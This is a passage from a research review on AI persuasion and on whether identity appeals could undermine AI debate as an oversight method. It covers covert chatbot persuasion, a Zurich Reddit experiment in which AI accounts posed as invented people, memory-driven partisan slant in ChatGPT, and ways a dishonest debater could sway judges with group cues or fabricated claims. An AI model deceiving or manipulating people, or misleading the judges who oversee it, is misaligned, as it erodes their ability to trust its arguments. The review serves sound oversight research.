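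Covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. (The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.) These shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 27 points, which is only a guess, the covert chatbot would have moved opinion by about one point and the open conversation by nearly 10. The latter is close to the *Levers* average.

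The smaller estimate is fairly imprecise. If the groups were equal in size and the analysis did not adjust for earlier opinions, its 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting would narrow the interval, but even an effect of 0.12 would be a third as large as the effect of the open conversation.

Part of the difference probably comes from how much each chatbot argued and when. The covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, and any effect of its early arguments had weeks to fade. The open conversation was entirely about the topic and came at the end. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

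Kalla randomized how openly the chatbot argued, not whether it used facts or identity appeals, so the trial doesn't settle which works better in ordinary use. Brief group cues might suit covert persuasion better than long lists of facts. A chatbot helping someone with a household budget could hardly work in ten facts about tariffs without the user noticing, but it could mention that families like theirs tend to oppose tariffs. Comparing two covert chatbots, one limited to facts and the other to group cues, would show whether one persuades more than the other.

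### The Reddit trial

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested persuasion on people without paying them or asking for their consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI-powered accounts to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Original posters award a "delta" to replies that lead them to reconsider. In their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers criticize earlier studies for relying on paid participants who know they are being observed.

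The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In all three, the system generated 16 possible replies, and a model used a knockout tournament to choose which one to post.

| Condition | What the models used | Share of comments awarded a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post's title and text | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| Personalized | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as another model inferred them from earlier posts and comments | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
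| Community-aligned | Further training on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
| Human commenters (not randomized) | | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

The inferred personal details raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points. With about 160 posts in each condition, the interval for that gain is roughly −7 to 10 points. The result is therefore consistent with the small gains from personalization in surveys, but the trial could easily have missed a larger, useful gain. The personalized AI had the highest success rate, but its lead over the generic condition could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that it had the highest persuasive power, as The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes it.

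The community-aligned condition comes closer to testing in-group style, because the researchers trained its model to write like a successful member of the forum. Its replies earned deltas only about half as often as those in the generic condition. But they all came from a version of GPT-4o, whereas the generic condition also used Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lower success rate could be due to the style, the choice of models or a loss of argument quality during the extra training.

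The accounts also posed as particular people, including a trauma counselor, a survivor of sexual assault and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. They found that 42.9% claimed an identity for the writer, and 67.2% either did so or referred to someone else's identity. But 74.8% cited outside sources such as laws or research reports, so many comments must have combined an identity with information.

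Many of the invented identities probably weren't in-group signals. Jaidka and Ahmed counted professions and personal experiences as identities, along with race, religion and politics. A trauma counselor can sound authoritative to readers who have never met one. The Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter might persuade white readers because they don't expect that view from him. Either identity would be an in-group signal only for readers who shared it.

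The researchers didn't randomize the invented identities, and the released archive doesn't show which condition each comment came from, so the trial can't show whether claiming an identity made a comment more persuasive. The researchers also commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because they excluded posts that later disappeared from the forum. If posts disappeared more often after one type of comment than another, even the randomized groups would no longer be comparable.

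The forum is also an unusual place to study attention, because its users aren't paid to read arguments but have asked for them. The typical AI comment was only 226 words long. Someone who posts there is probably more willing to consider a list of facts than a voter who gets an unexpected text message.

The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the trial, but the forum's users never agreed to take part. The moderators told users about the trial on April 26, 2025, after it had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers withdrew their preprint and decided not to publish the results, so the success rates have not been peer reviewed.

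### Political answers with ChatGPT's memory on

The covert chatbot and the Reddit accounts were set up to persuade people. A Princeton University team instead studied what an ordinary chatbot does with information about its user when nobody has told it to persuade them. The team reported preliminary results on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). In the last days before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races let a browser extension send political questions through their own accounts.

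The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Memory lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Participants told the researchers their party and voting intentions, but the researchers never passed this to ChatGPT. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

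ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers needed repeated answers to measure its normal variation. Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers with the same memory setting did, a 20% increase over the normal variation.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or a little under 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Compared with the answers without memory, 19% were at least a point closer to the user's party and 14% were at least a point further away. The shift was 0.11 standard deviations for Democrats and 0.08 for Republicans, although the Republican shift, taken by itself, could be due to chance.

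The slant seems to have come mainly from what the answers emphasized. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Turning memory on didn't change the political leaning of the sources ChatGPT cited or how positively it described the candidates. But for Democratic users, turning memory on reduced the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%, with no clear change for Republican users.

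The order of the names is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the AI judges. The judges could have political leanings, but a constant leaning would affect answers with and without memory equally and cancel out in the comparison. It would be a bigger problem if the judges mistook some other effect of memory, such as a change in the topics an answer covered, for partisan slant.

Some shifts were larger for particular types of question. Democrats' answers moved 0.24 standard deviations towards their party on voting advice, and Republicans' moved 0.31 on local election news. These two results need confirmation because they are among eight, one for each party on each of four types of question.

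CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports a repeat of the audit with 167 users about a week after the election. Answers with memory again leaned towards the user's party, by 0.08 standard deviations. Taken alone, this result could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it is close to the first. ChatGPT also named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers, compared with 2 of 576 before the election, though memory made no substantial difference to these suggestions.

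ChatGPT therefore seems to adapt its political answers slightly to a user's party without instruction. It might instead be responding to the user's interests, such as the cost of childcare, and not to their party.

The Princeton researchers measured the slant of ChatGPT's answers but not whether it changed anyone's opinions, so its persuasive effect in ordinary use is still unknown. A slant towards the user's side might strengthen their existing views or pass unnoticed. To find out, researchers could randomly turn memory on or off for several weeks and compare people's opinions before and after. If the effect were as small as the 0.034 standard deviations in Kalla's trial, they would need nearly 10,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, even if earlier opinions explained about two-thirds of the variation in later ones.

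## What the findings imply for AI debate

The results so far give some reason not to worry much about in-group signals in AI debate. People respond mainly to information, and a voice that matches their partisanship adds about a point or less to the persuasive effect. A debater that focuses on presenting evidence should therefore beat one that focuses on sounding like the judge, and the verdict should depend on the substance of the arguments.

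The first premise comes from experiments in which some persuaders had far more information to offer than others and nobody argued back. In a debate, the two sides are usually copies of the same model with access to the same sources, so neither can count on having much more information than the other.

The second premise is uncertain. The estimate of about a point comes from the role-play experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose readers often didn't recognize the intended party, so a signal that judges do recognize could have a larger effect. But judges in an AI debate normally know that both debaters are machines, so few would believe one that said "I'm a conservative too". A debater could more plausibly present its position as the group's own, for example by saying "conservatives have always defended this principle". Coppock thinks such group cues are powerful, but none of the experiments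 described so far isolated their effect.

Judges who are persuaded by information don't necessarily favor accurate arguments, because the total number of claims predicts persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

### Two debaters with the same evidence

A simple model shows why equal access to information matters. It is only an illustration, since nobody has estimated these numbers in a debate. Let debater A make $n_A$ claims and debater B make $n_B$. Let $s$ be 1 for a debater that uses an in-group signal and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $g$ be the number of points the signal is worth. Then

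$$\text{shift towards A} = 0.3\,(n_A - n_B) + g\,(s_A - s_B).$$

If A makes 25 claims and B makes 10, information puts A 4.5 points ahead. Suppose only B uses a signal and $g$ is 1. Then A is still 3.5 points ahead. But if both make 15 claims, information gives neither side an advantage, and B wins by a point without having a better case.

The figure of 0.3 points per claim may be too high. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of the models' responses, the results implied 0.17 points per claim. At that rate, A's 15 extra claims are worth only 2.5 points, and a one-point signal is worth about six claims instead of three.

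The right value of $g$ depends on how both debaters sound. If one debater speaks in the voice of the judge's party and the other in the voice of the opposing party, the matching comparison from the role-play experiment is aligned against misaligned, where the average difference was 1.1 points and the largest was 4.26. If the other debater stays neutral instead, the matching comparison is aligned against no role, where the average difference was almost zero. So sounding like the judge's opponents may hurt a debater more than sounding like the judge helps. Either debater could sound partisan without trying, because some positions sound partisan no matter who argues for them.

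A debater could also attach the label to its opponent, as in "you've just heard the standard progressive line". This resembles the accusation of bias that made ChatGPT's corrections 28% less effective. If such a label made each of the opponent's claims 28% less persuasive, the accuser would gain 1.3 points with 15 claims on each side and 3.1 points with 37. The label's effect would therefore grow as the debate became more informative, which a model that simply adds the effects of identity and information can't represent.

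### How many verdicts a small push would change

A debate ends in a verdict, so a push matters only if it moves a judge past the midpoint. Suppose that after an even debate, judges' leanings follow a normal distribution around 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and that anyone above 50 votes for A. A push of $d$ points then changes this share of the verdicts:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{20}\right) - \frac{1}{2},$$

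where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A push of 1 point changes about 2% of verdicts and a push of 4.26 points about 8%. Even the 4.5 points from 15 extra claims would change only 9%.

These shares depend on how the judges' leanings are distributed. If their leanings centre on 70 instead of 50, a one-point push changes only 1.2% of verdicts. If they centre on 50 with a standard deviation of 10, it changes 4%. A signal therefore changes the most verdicts on close questions, where judges also most need the debate.

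The risk from identity appeals also depends on the subject. A party signal would probably have little effect in a debate about whether a piece of code contains a security flaw, because no political party has a position on that. A debater might still appeal to a professional group by saying "any working engineer knows this". Appeals to party and religion are a more serious risk on questions about public health, economics or history, where people already associate the possible answers with one side or another.

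### Debates before judges who already hold a view

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018, and many early experiments tested it on reading comprehension. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see and argue for different answers to a question about it. Human judges were up to 88% accurate and did better than model judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate helped less when the debaters had no hidden text to draw on. In that setting, it did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

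Reading comprehension is a poor test of identity appeals because no group has a stake in the plot of an obscure story. Two later teams chose judges based on the judges' existing beliefs and compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is right half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans through an online panel to act as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of them. Two copies of GPT-4o debated factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Each debate lasted three rounds. Both debaters had reference sources, and the judges could ask questions.

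In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technical topics that few people know much about. About half the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each.

| Experiment | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
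|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The second experiment's larger gain calls for some caution because its judges started below 50% accuracy. If they had all replaced their first answers with coin flips, accuracy would have risen by 8.7 points. The percentages also imply that the debate condition had only about 92 judges, so it is unclear whether their final accuracy was above chance.

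The COVID-19 result is more relevant to identity because views on the pandemic followed political lines in the United States. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points among mainstream judges and 7.0 points among sceptical ones. These similar gains are broadly what Coppock's theory of parallel movement would predict.

An opponent also protected judges from bad arguments. Mainstream judges switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Consultancy most resembles the persuasion experiments, since nobody contradicts the persuader. The effects of claims and identity appeals measured with one persuader may therefore shrink when a second one can reply.

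But a modest advantage for the dishonest side could still undo much of the gain in accuracy. In the normal model above, an accuracy of 70.1% means that judges lean towards the truth by about 10.5 points on average. If the dishonest side always had a signal worth 1 point, accuracy would fall to about 68%. If the signal were worth 4.26 points, accuracy would fall to about 62%, slightly below where the judges started. This last case is pessimistic because it uses the largest of six comparisons and assumes the honest side does nothing in response.

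Neither experiment shows how judges respond to such a signal. The debaters didn't know the human judges' beliefs. When Rahman and colleagues had two models label the persuasion strategies, conflicting evidence appeared in about two-thirds of debates, while rapport and stories were rare. No published debate experiment seems to randomize in-group signals.

### When only the presentation differs

The closest evidence comes from an experiment on other kinds of rhetoric in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). It used detective stories in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters drew on the same facts and could not invent new ones. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment and left the other side's unchanged. Each of 369 people judged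 one debate.

The four kinds of rewriting made the argument longer, added technical or legal jargon, relied on logical fallacies, or used early information to anchor the judge's view. Together, they moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In the normal model, a shift of that size takes a push of a little over 4 points, equivalent to 14 or 15 extra claims.

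Presentation can therefore matter a lot when the evidence is equal. But the size of the effect is weak evidence about the power of in-group signals. The longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason, so they differed in more than style. The researchers also tested each rewritten debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in the intended direction and none changed the other way. Selecting debates this way makes sense for studying a debater that searches for whatever works, but it probably produces a larger effect than an ordinary choice of style would.

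Jargon is perhaps the closest of the four to an identity appeal, because it makes the speaker sound like a certain kind of person, though that person is an expert rather than a member of the audience's own group. It moved verdicts by 7.2 points, but the interval ran from −3.9 to 17.8.

An experiment on in-group signals could use much the same design. One debater's speech would include "most conservatives accept this", and the comparison speech would have "most people accept this" in the same place. Giving the signal to A for half of the judges and to B for the other half doubles the difference between the groups. A one-point push would then produce a gap of about 4 percentage points in the verdicts. An experiment would need about 4,900 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, but only about 280 if the push were 4.26 points. An experiment the size of Liu and colleagues' would probably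 detect the larger effect and miss the smaller one.

### What the other debater can do

Since both debaters can signal, the effects might cancel. In the simple model, each debater gains $g$ by signalling, regardless of what the other does, so both signal and the net shift is zero. Signalling takes up a few words that could have gone to argument, but the judge reaches the same verdict.

If both debaters appeal to the judge's identity, the appeals cancel only if they work equally well for both positions, which is doubtful. "As conservatives, we should oppose this tax" sounds more natural than "as conservatives, we should support it". The role-play results give a rough idea of the possible imbalance. Compared with GPT-4 playing no role, a voice matching the reader's party made the argument that elections are rigged 2.55 points more persuasive and the argument that they aren't rigged 2.44 points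 less persuasive. If those effects carried over to a debate in which both sides matched the judge's party, the judge would end up about 5 points closer to believing that elections are rigged. The same calculation gives a shift of 2.5 points in favour of deportations and almost none for vaccine mandates. These estimates are noisy and come from messages that people read one at a time, but they show that a tactic available to both debaters may help one more than the other.

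A debater can also point out its opponent's identity signal, for example by saying "you've heard which party holds this view, but not whether it's true". At the rate models made claims under the length limit, those 12 words would take up less space than half a claim. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that noticing a tactic helps. Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, only 30% of judges identified it, and they had no help from the opposing debater, whose speeches the researchers had left unchanged.

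If noticing caused the whole difference, an opponent that made every judge notice would remove the tactic's advantage. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict. Judges who had already decided against a debater may have been more willing to call it biased, which could explain part of the difference. It is also unclear whether judges would resent an in-group signal once an opponent pointed it out. People generally disapprove of fallacies, but many think it reasonable to care what their own side believes.

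### Better evidence and less room for it

The honest debater may have more useful claims to make, because it can cite real documents and doesn't have to keep a false story consistent. If each useful claim adds 0.3 points, it needs about three more than its opponent to offset a one-point signal, and about 14 more to offset a signal worth 4.26 points.

This advantage depends on judges rewarding true claims more than false ones. In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A dishonest debater could therefore make up for a shortage of evidence by inventing some.

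In a debate, though, the opponent can challenge false claims. Suppose both debaters make 20 claims, all of the honest debater's claims are true, and half of the other's are false. If the honest debater exposes four of the ten false claims and the judge ignores those four, the honest debater gains 1.2 points. This is just enough to outweigh a one-point signal, before counting the words used on rebuttals. Exposing all ten would gain 3 points, and would be easier if both sides had to quote from sources the judge can check, since an invented quotation is easy to disprove.

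Word limits make the honest debater's task harder in one way. If it can make 10% more claims than its opponent, that lead is worth 1.1 points when the opponent makes 37 claims but less than 0.4 when the opponent makes 12. A signal such as "conservatives have always believed this" takes five words under either limit, so its effect may shrink very little. The debaters in the experiment by Carro and colleagues had 300 words each, slightly fewer than the models that made about 12 claims under the length limit.

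But removing the limit would allow longer arguments, which had the largest estimated effect of the four tactics that Liu and colleagues tested, at 11.1 points, although that estimate alone was not significant. It would also let a debater make more claims than anyone has time to check. It might be better to keep the limit and give judges access to the sources, so that a debater can support a short claim with a long document without reciting it.

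Liu and colleagues also suggest directing judges' attention to particular kinds of evidence. Judges who focused on physical evidence when they explained their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But more careful judges may have been more likely to mention physical evidence, so an experiment would have to randomly assign which judges are told to focus on it. That instruction might also draw judges' attention away from group signals.

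### Panels of judges

An in-group signal aimed at one judge may repel another. If a signal raises support by a point among conservatives and lowers it by a point among progressives, average support on a panel split evenly between them does not change. The results for the donation posts and the vaccine messages suggest that the signal could even lower average support, since a mismatch reduced their appeal while a match did not increase it.

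A panel whose members belong to the same group makes the problem worse. Suppose three judges each have a 60% chance of being right and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the panel is right 64.8% of the time. If a signal from the dishonest side lowers each judge's chance to 58%, the panel's falls to 61.9%, so a loss of 2 points per judge becomes almost 3 for the panel. If the signal instead puts one judge off, raising that judge's chance to 62% while lowering the other two to 58%, the panel's falls only to 63.8%.

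In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, combining human judges' answers by a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve human judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. The researchers created the voting panels afterwards from individual answers and didn't vary the judges' political groups, so the result supports voting in general more than politically mixed panels.

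Mixing two parties on a panel also protects only against appeals to party. Conservatives and progressives may still share a nationality, a profession or a native language, and a debater could appeal to that instead. Whoever selects the panel would have to know which groups matter for the question.

### Model judges

Many proposals replace human judges with models to save time. A model's training may give it political leanings, and a user can assign it an identity, even though it belongs to no church or party. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges personas that copied the human judges' age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

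Accuracy was no lower when the debaters knew the judge's persona, which suggests that knowing the judge's politics did not help the dishonest debater win through identity appeals. Both debaters received the same information, though, so their appeals may have cancelled out, or neither may have made any. The experiment is reassuring about telling both debaters who the judge is, but it can't show what happens when only one of them uses the information.

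AI debaters may well be inclined to use identity appeals. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, let four models choose which side of a moral or political question to defend. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own, the model often switched to the judge's side, which it rarely did without the description. Most debate experiments assign each debater a position, but the debater can still choose how to present it.

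The judge in those debates was a smaller model with no persona. It picked the same answer to a given question in about 85% of repeated debates, regardless of which models were arguing and which side each defended. The researchers attribute this largely to the judge's prior beliefs, although one answer may also have been easier to defend. Either way, most of its verdicts were probably too one-sided for a small gain in persuasiveness to change.

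Assigned beliefs can be even harder to shift. In their later experiment, Carro and colleagues instructed model judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. The debate moved it further in the direction it already leaned, which did not happen with the human judges in the COVID-19 experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, so the pattern varies between models. Carro and colleagues also told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons, and some models may have given more weight to the first instruction.

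Holding a belief stubbornly is different from favoring one's own group. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of models that play jurors, comes closer to testing identity. It pairs cases that have the same evidence but differ in the defendant's background and speech. The defendant might be a poor Black woman in one version and a rich, educated Black woman in the other. Because background and speech change together, either could explain a difference in verdicts. For AI debate, researchers could keep every argument the same and change only the group that a debater says supports its position. They could then give the judge a persona that either belongs to that group or doesn't.

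## Whether identity appeals gain power as models improve

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and an identity signal that added a point in 2023 may add more now. There are three possible changes, and each needs its own evidence. Newer models might be more persuasive in every way. Identity might also account for a growing share of their persuasion. Or training might lead models to use identity appeals more often, even if each appeal works no better than before.

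For AI debate, the size of the identity effect matters more than its share of the total persuasive effect, because information cancels out when both debaters have the same evidence. Suppose identity accounts for a tenth of a 10-point persuasive effect, and a better model moves opinion by 15 points with the same mix of tactics. The identity effect then grows from 1 point to 1.5 points, although its share stays the same.

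### How much persuasion grows with scale and training

Early evidence suggested that larger models would soon stop becoming more persuasive. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) compared single messages of about 150 to 250 words from 24 models, in an experiment with 25,982 American adults. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points (converted from the published slope). But the two leading models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

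The larger models' advantage seemed to come from more reliably writing messages that were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for a score of these qualities, model size no longer predicted persuasion. Message length and the proportion of moral or emotional words didn't predict it either. Since the leading models already had perfect scores, the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to level off soon.

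Conversations leave more room for improvement. In the *Levers* experiments, a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinion 3.6 points further than a 200-word message from the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared 17 models whose initial training had used very different amounts of computation. Persuasion rose by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in computation (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), and by 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had given identical chat training.

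Among models with their developers' own training, the slope was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. In Study 2, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were equally persuasive, at about 8.5 points each. In Study 3, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, which are both probably much larger models.

Post-training explains some of these differences better than size does. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive across all the conditions of Study 3. That is more than the 3.19 points the fitted trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

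The newer GPT-4o also made far more claims. It averaged 27.8 per conversation with the information prompt, compared with 10.9 for the older version, and 9.4 with the other prompts, compared with 2.9. Weighting the eight prompts equally gives a difference of about 7.8 claims. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims account for 2.3 of the 3.5 points. The rest could come from better arguments, a better manner or, conceivably, better appeals to identity.

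Later models have not clearly been more persuasive. In the comparison with expert persuaders, which included models from 2026, the models moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points. GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o exceeded 15 points with the information prompt in *Levers*. The issues and participants differed, so this doesn't show a decline in persuasiveness, but there is no sign of rapid growth either.

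### Whether identity accounts for more of the effect

Hackenburg and colleagues reported the gain from personalization by study, type of model and training method, but not by model size. Their public data would allow a rough estimate by size. Judging by the published standard errors, comparing the larger and smaller halves of the open models in Study 1 would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.7 points, several times the average gain from personalization. The role-play experiment can't show how the gain varies between models because it used only GPT-4.

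The norms prompt, which told models to show that others in the participant's community agreed, is a rough substitute because Hackenburg and colleagues used it in every study as the models changed. The table compares the norms and information prompts with the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

| Conversations | Models | Norms prompt: gain (points) | Norms prompt: extra claims | Information prompt: gain (points) |
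|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first | 13 models, mostly open | 0.54 | 1.7 | 1.41 |
| Study 1, second | GPT-4o | 0.21 | 1.8 | 2.65 |
| Study 2 | Llama, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 0.32 | 2.7 | 2.05 |
| Study 3 | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | −0.91 | 7.6 | 2.81 |

In Study 3, the norms prompt added 7.6 claims per conversation but made the models less persuasive. If each claim added 0.3 points, the prompt should have increased persuasion by 2.3 points, but its actual effect was about 3.2 points lower than that. Statements about who else supports a policy may persuade people much less than other claims do. Moral reframing also fell further behind the basic prompt, from 0.53 points in the first conversations to 1.82 points in Study 3.

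These gains shrank as models improved, while the advantage of the information prompt roughly doubled. But the issues also changed after the first conversations, and a strong model may already choose good tactics under the basic prompt, in which case any other instruction only hinders it. The trend is some evidence against social appeals in general becoming more powerful with better models, but weaker evidence about appeals to the reader's party or religion, which the norms prompt didn't specify.

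### Arguments for growth

One argument starts from diminishing returns to information. In the expert comparison, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. If the drop of 4.2 points from 37 claims to 12 came entirely from the missing claims, the effect of $n$ claims follows

$$E(n) = c + 3.73 \ln n,$$

where $c$ is a constant. A signal worth one point then has the same effect as increasing the number of claims by about 31%. That is about four extra claims for a model that makes 12, but 11 for a model that makes 37 and 23 for one that makes 74. As models add more claims, a short signal becomes a much cheaper way to gain the next point.

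The signal therefore takes less effort relative to making claims, but it isn't more powerful. In a debate, the honest side can offset it by making 31% more claims than its opponent, whether the opponent makes 12 or 74. But that requires four more claims in the first case and 23 in the second, and the honest side may run out of good ones.

Better imitation could increase the power of the signal itself. Readers of the role-play messages identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time, and a newer model might do much better. At that rate, the earlier illustration turned a 6-point gap between a perceived ally and a perceived opponent into an observed difference of only 1.1 points. Suppose a better model raises recognition to 90%, with 5% of readers naming the other party and 5% naming neither. The observed difference becomes

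$$(0.90 - 0.05) \times 6 = 5.1.$$

Readers whose loyalties hadn't changed would now respond more than four times as strongly to the role-play. However, the 6-point figure is very uncertain, and the data are also compatible with no gap. This kind of growth is also limited because recognition can't exceed 100%. It applies only to signals that depend on style, since even a weak model can write "I'm a Republican too" clearly enough.

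In a debate, signaling identity through style may be more useful than appealing to it openly. An opponent can quote an open appeal and object to it, but would find it harder to object to a tone of voice or a familiar turn of phrase. If better models become good at signaling identity this way, judges may respond to signals that neither they nor the other debater can identify.

Models are also getting more information about their users. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly towards the user's party when memory was on. A longer record of conversations could help a model choose whether to appeal to someone's party or their profession.

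### Arguments against growth

The *Levers* models already had much of this information, and the estimated gain stayed under one point with every method. A better model could gain more by using the same data more skilfully, but only if different people are persuaded by different messages.

Suppose one message moves conservatives by 9.5 points and progressives by 8.5, while another does the reverse. In an evenly divided population, giving everyone the same message produces an average effect of 9 points. Giving each group the message that works better on it raises the average to 9.5. No model, however capable, can gain more than half a point by choosing between these two messages, because the groups respond to them so similarly. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small gains they found as support for theories in which such differences between people are small.

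The expert comparison fits this reading. Hackenburg and colleagues examined 14 characteristics of the participants, including demographic, political and psychological ones. The models' lead over human persuaders clearly varied with only two, and neither was a group identity. The lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the position and among those who knew less about the issue. A model that gives everyone plenty of information would plausibly do best with those who know least.

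This argument applies only to messages like those in the experiments. A message that opens with an in-group signal might attract one party and repel the other, creating the large differences between readers that the existing messages lack. In the example above, the gain from matching would rise to 3 points if each message moved its own side by 12 points and the other side by 6. It is still unknown whether better models could write such messages.

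The 2026 models that beat the human experts, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, apparently did so in large part through the number of claims they made. But they were following instructions to persuade with information, so it is also unknown how well they could persuade with identity appeals.

### What optimization has found so far

An optimization method that searches for whatever persuades people might arrive at claims, identity appeals or something nobody has thought of. The reward model in *Levers* comes closest to such a search. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations from Study 1 to predict from an unfinished conversation how far the participant's opinion would eventually move.

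Choosing replies with the reward model made the open Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive. It raised the effect of the small Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. For models with their developers' own training, the reward model added an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models wrote more uniform replies, which left the reward model less to choose from.

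The reward model also increased the number of claims the Llama models made, but only by 1.15 per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. Something else about the chosen replies must have mattered, unless the extra claims were unusually persuasive. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned rose by 3.3 points out of 100, which suggests the replies contained more useful information, though such ratings may partly reflect the persuasion itself. Comparing the chosen replies with the rejected ones would show whether the reward model favoured identity appeals.

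The reward model might have missed identity appeals because its training data probably contained few accurate appeals to party from which to learn that they worked. The data included the participants' party and ideology, but Hackenburg and colleagues added these details after the conversations, so GPT-4o did not have them when it wrote its replies. It could hardly have written "Labour voters like you" unless the participant had mentioned Labour.

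The method also can't make a rare tactic common. If a model uses a tactic in a share $p$ of its replies and writes $k$ candidates, the chance that at least one candidate contains the tactic is

$$1 - (1-p)^k \leq kp.$$

The researchers used 12 candidate replies in Study 2 and 20 in Study 3. A tactic that appears in one reply in 1,000 would therefore appear in at most 2% of the chosen replies, even if the reward model always preferred it. The researchers also kept the strategy prompt fixed within each conversation, so a model told to use information could offer only variations on that strategy. For this reason, they think the measured gain is probably a lower limit.

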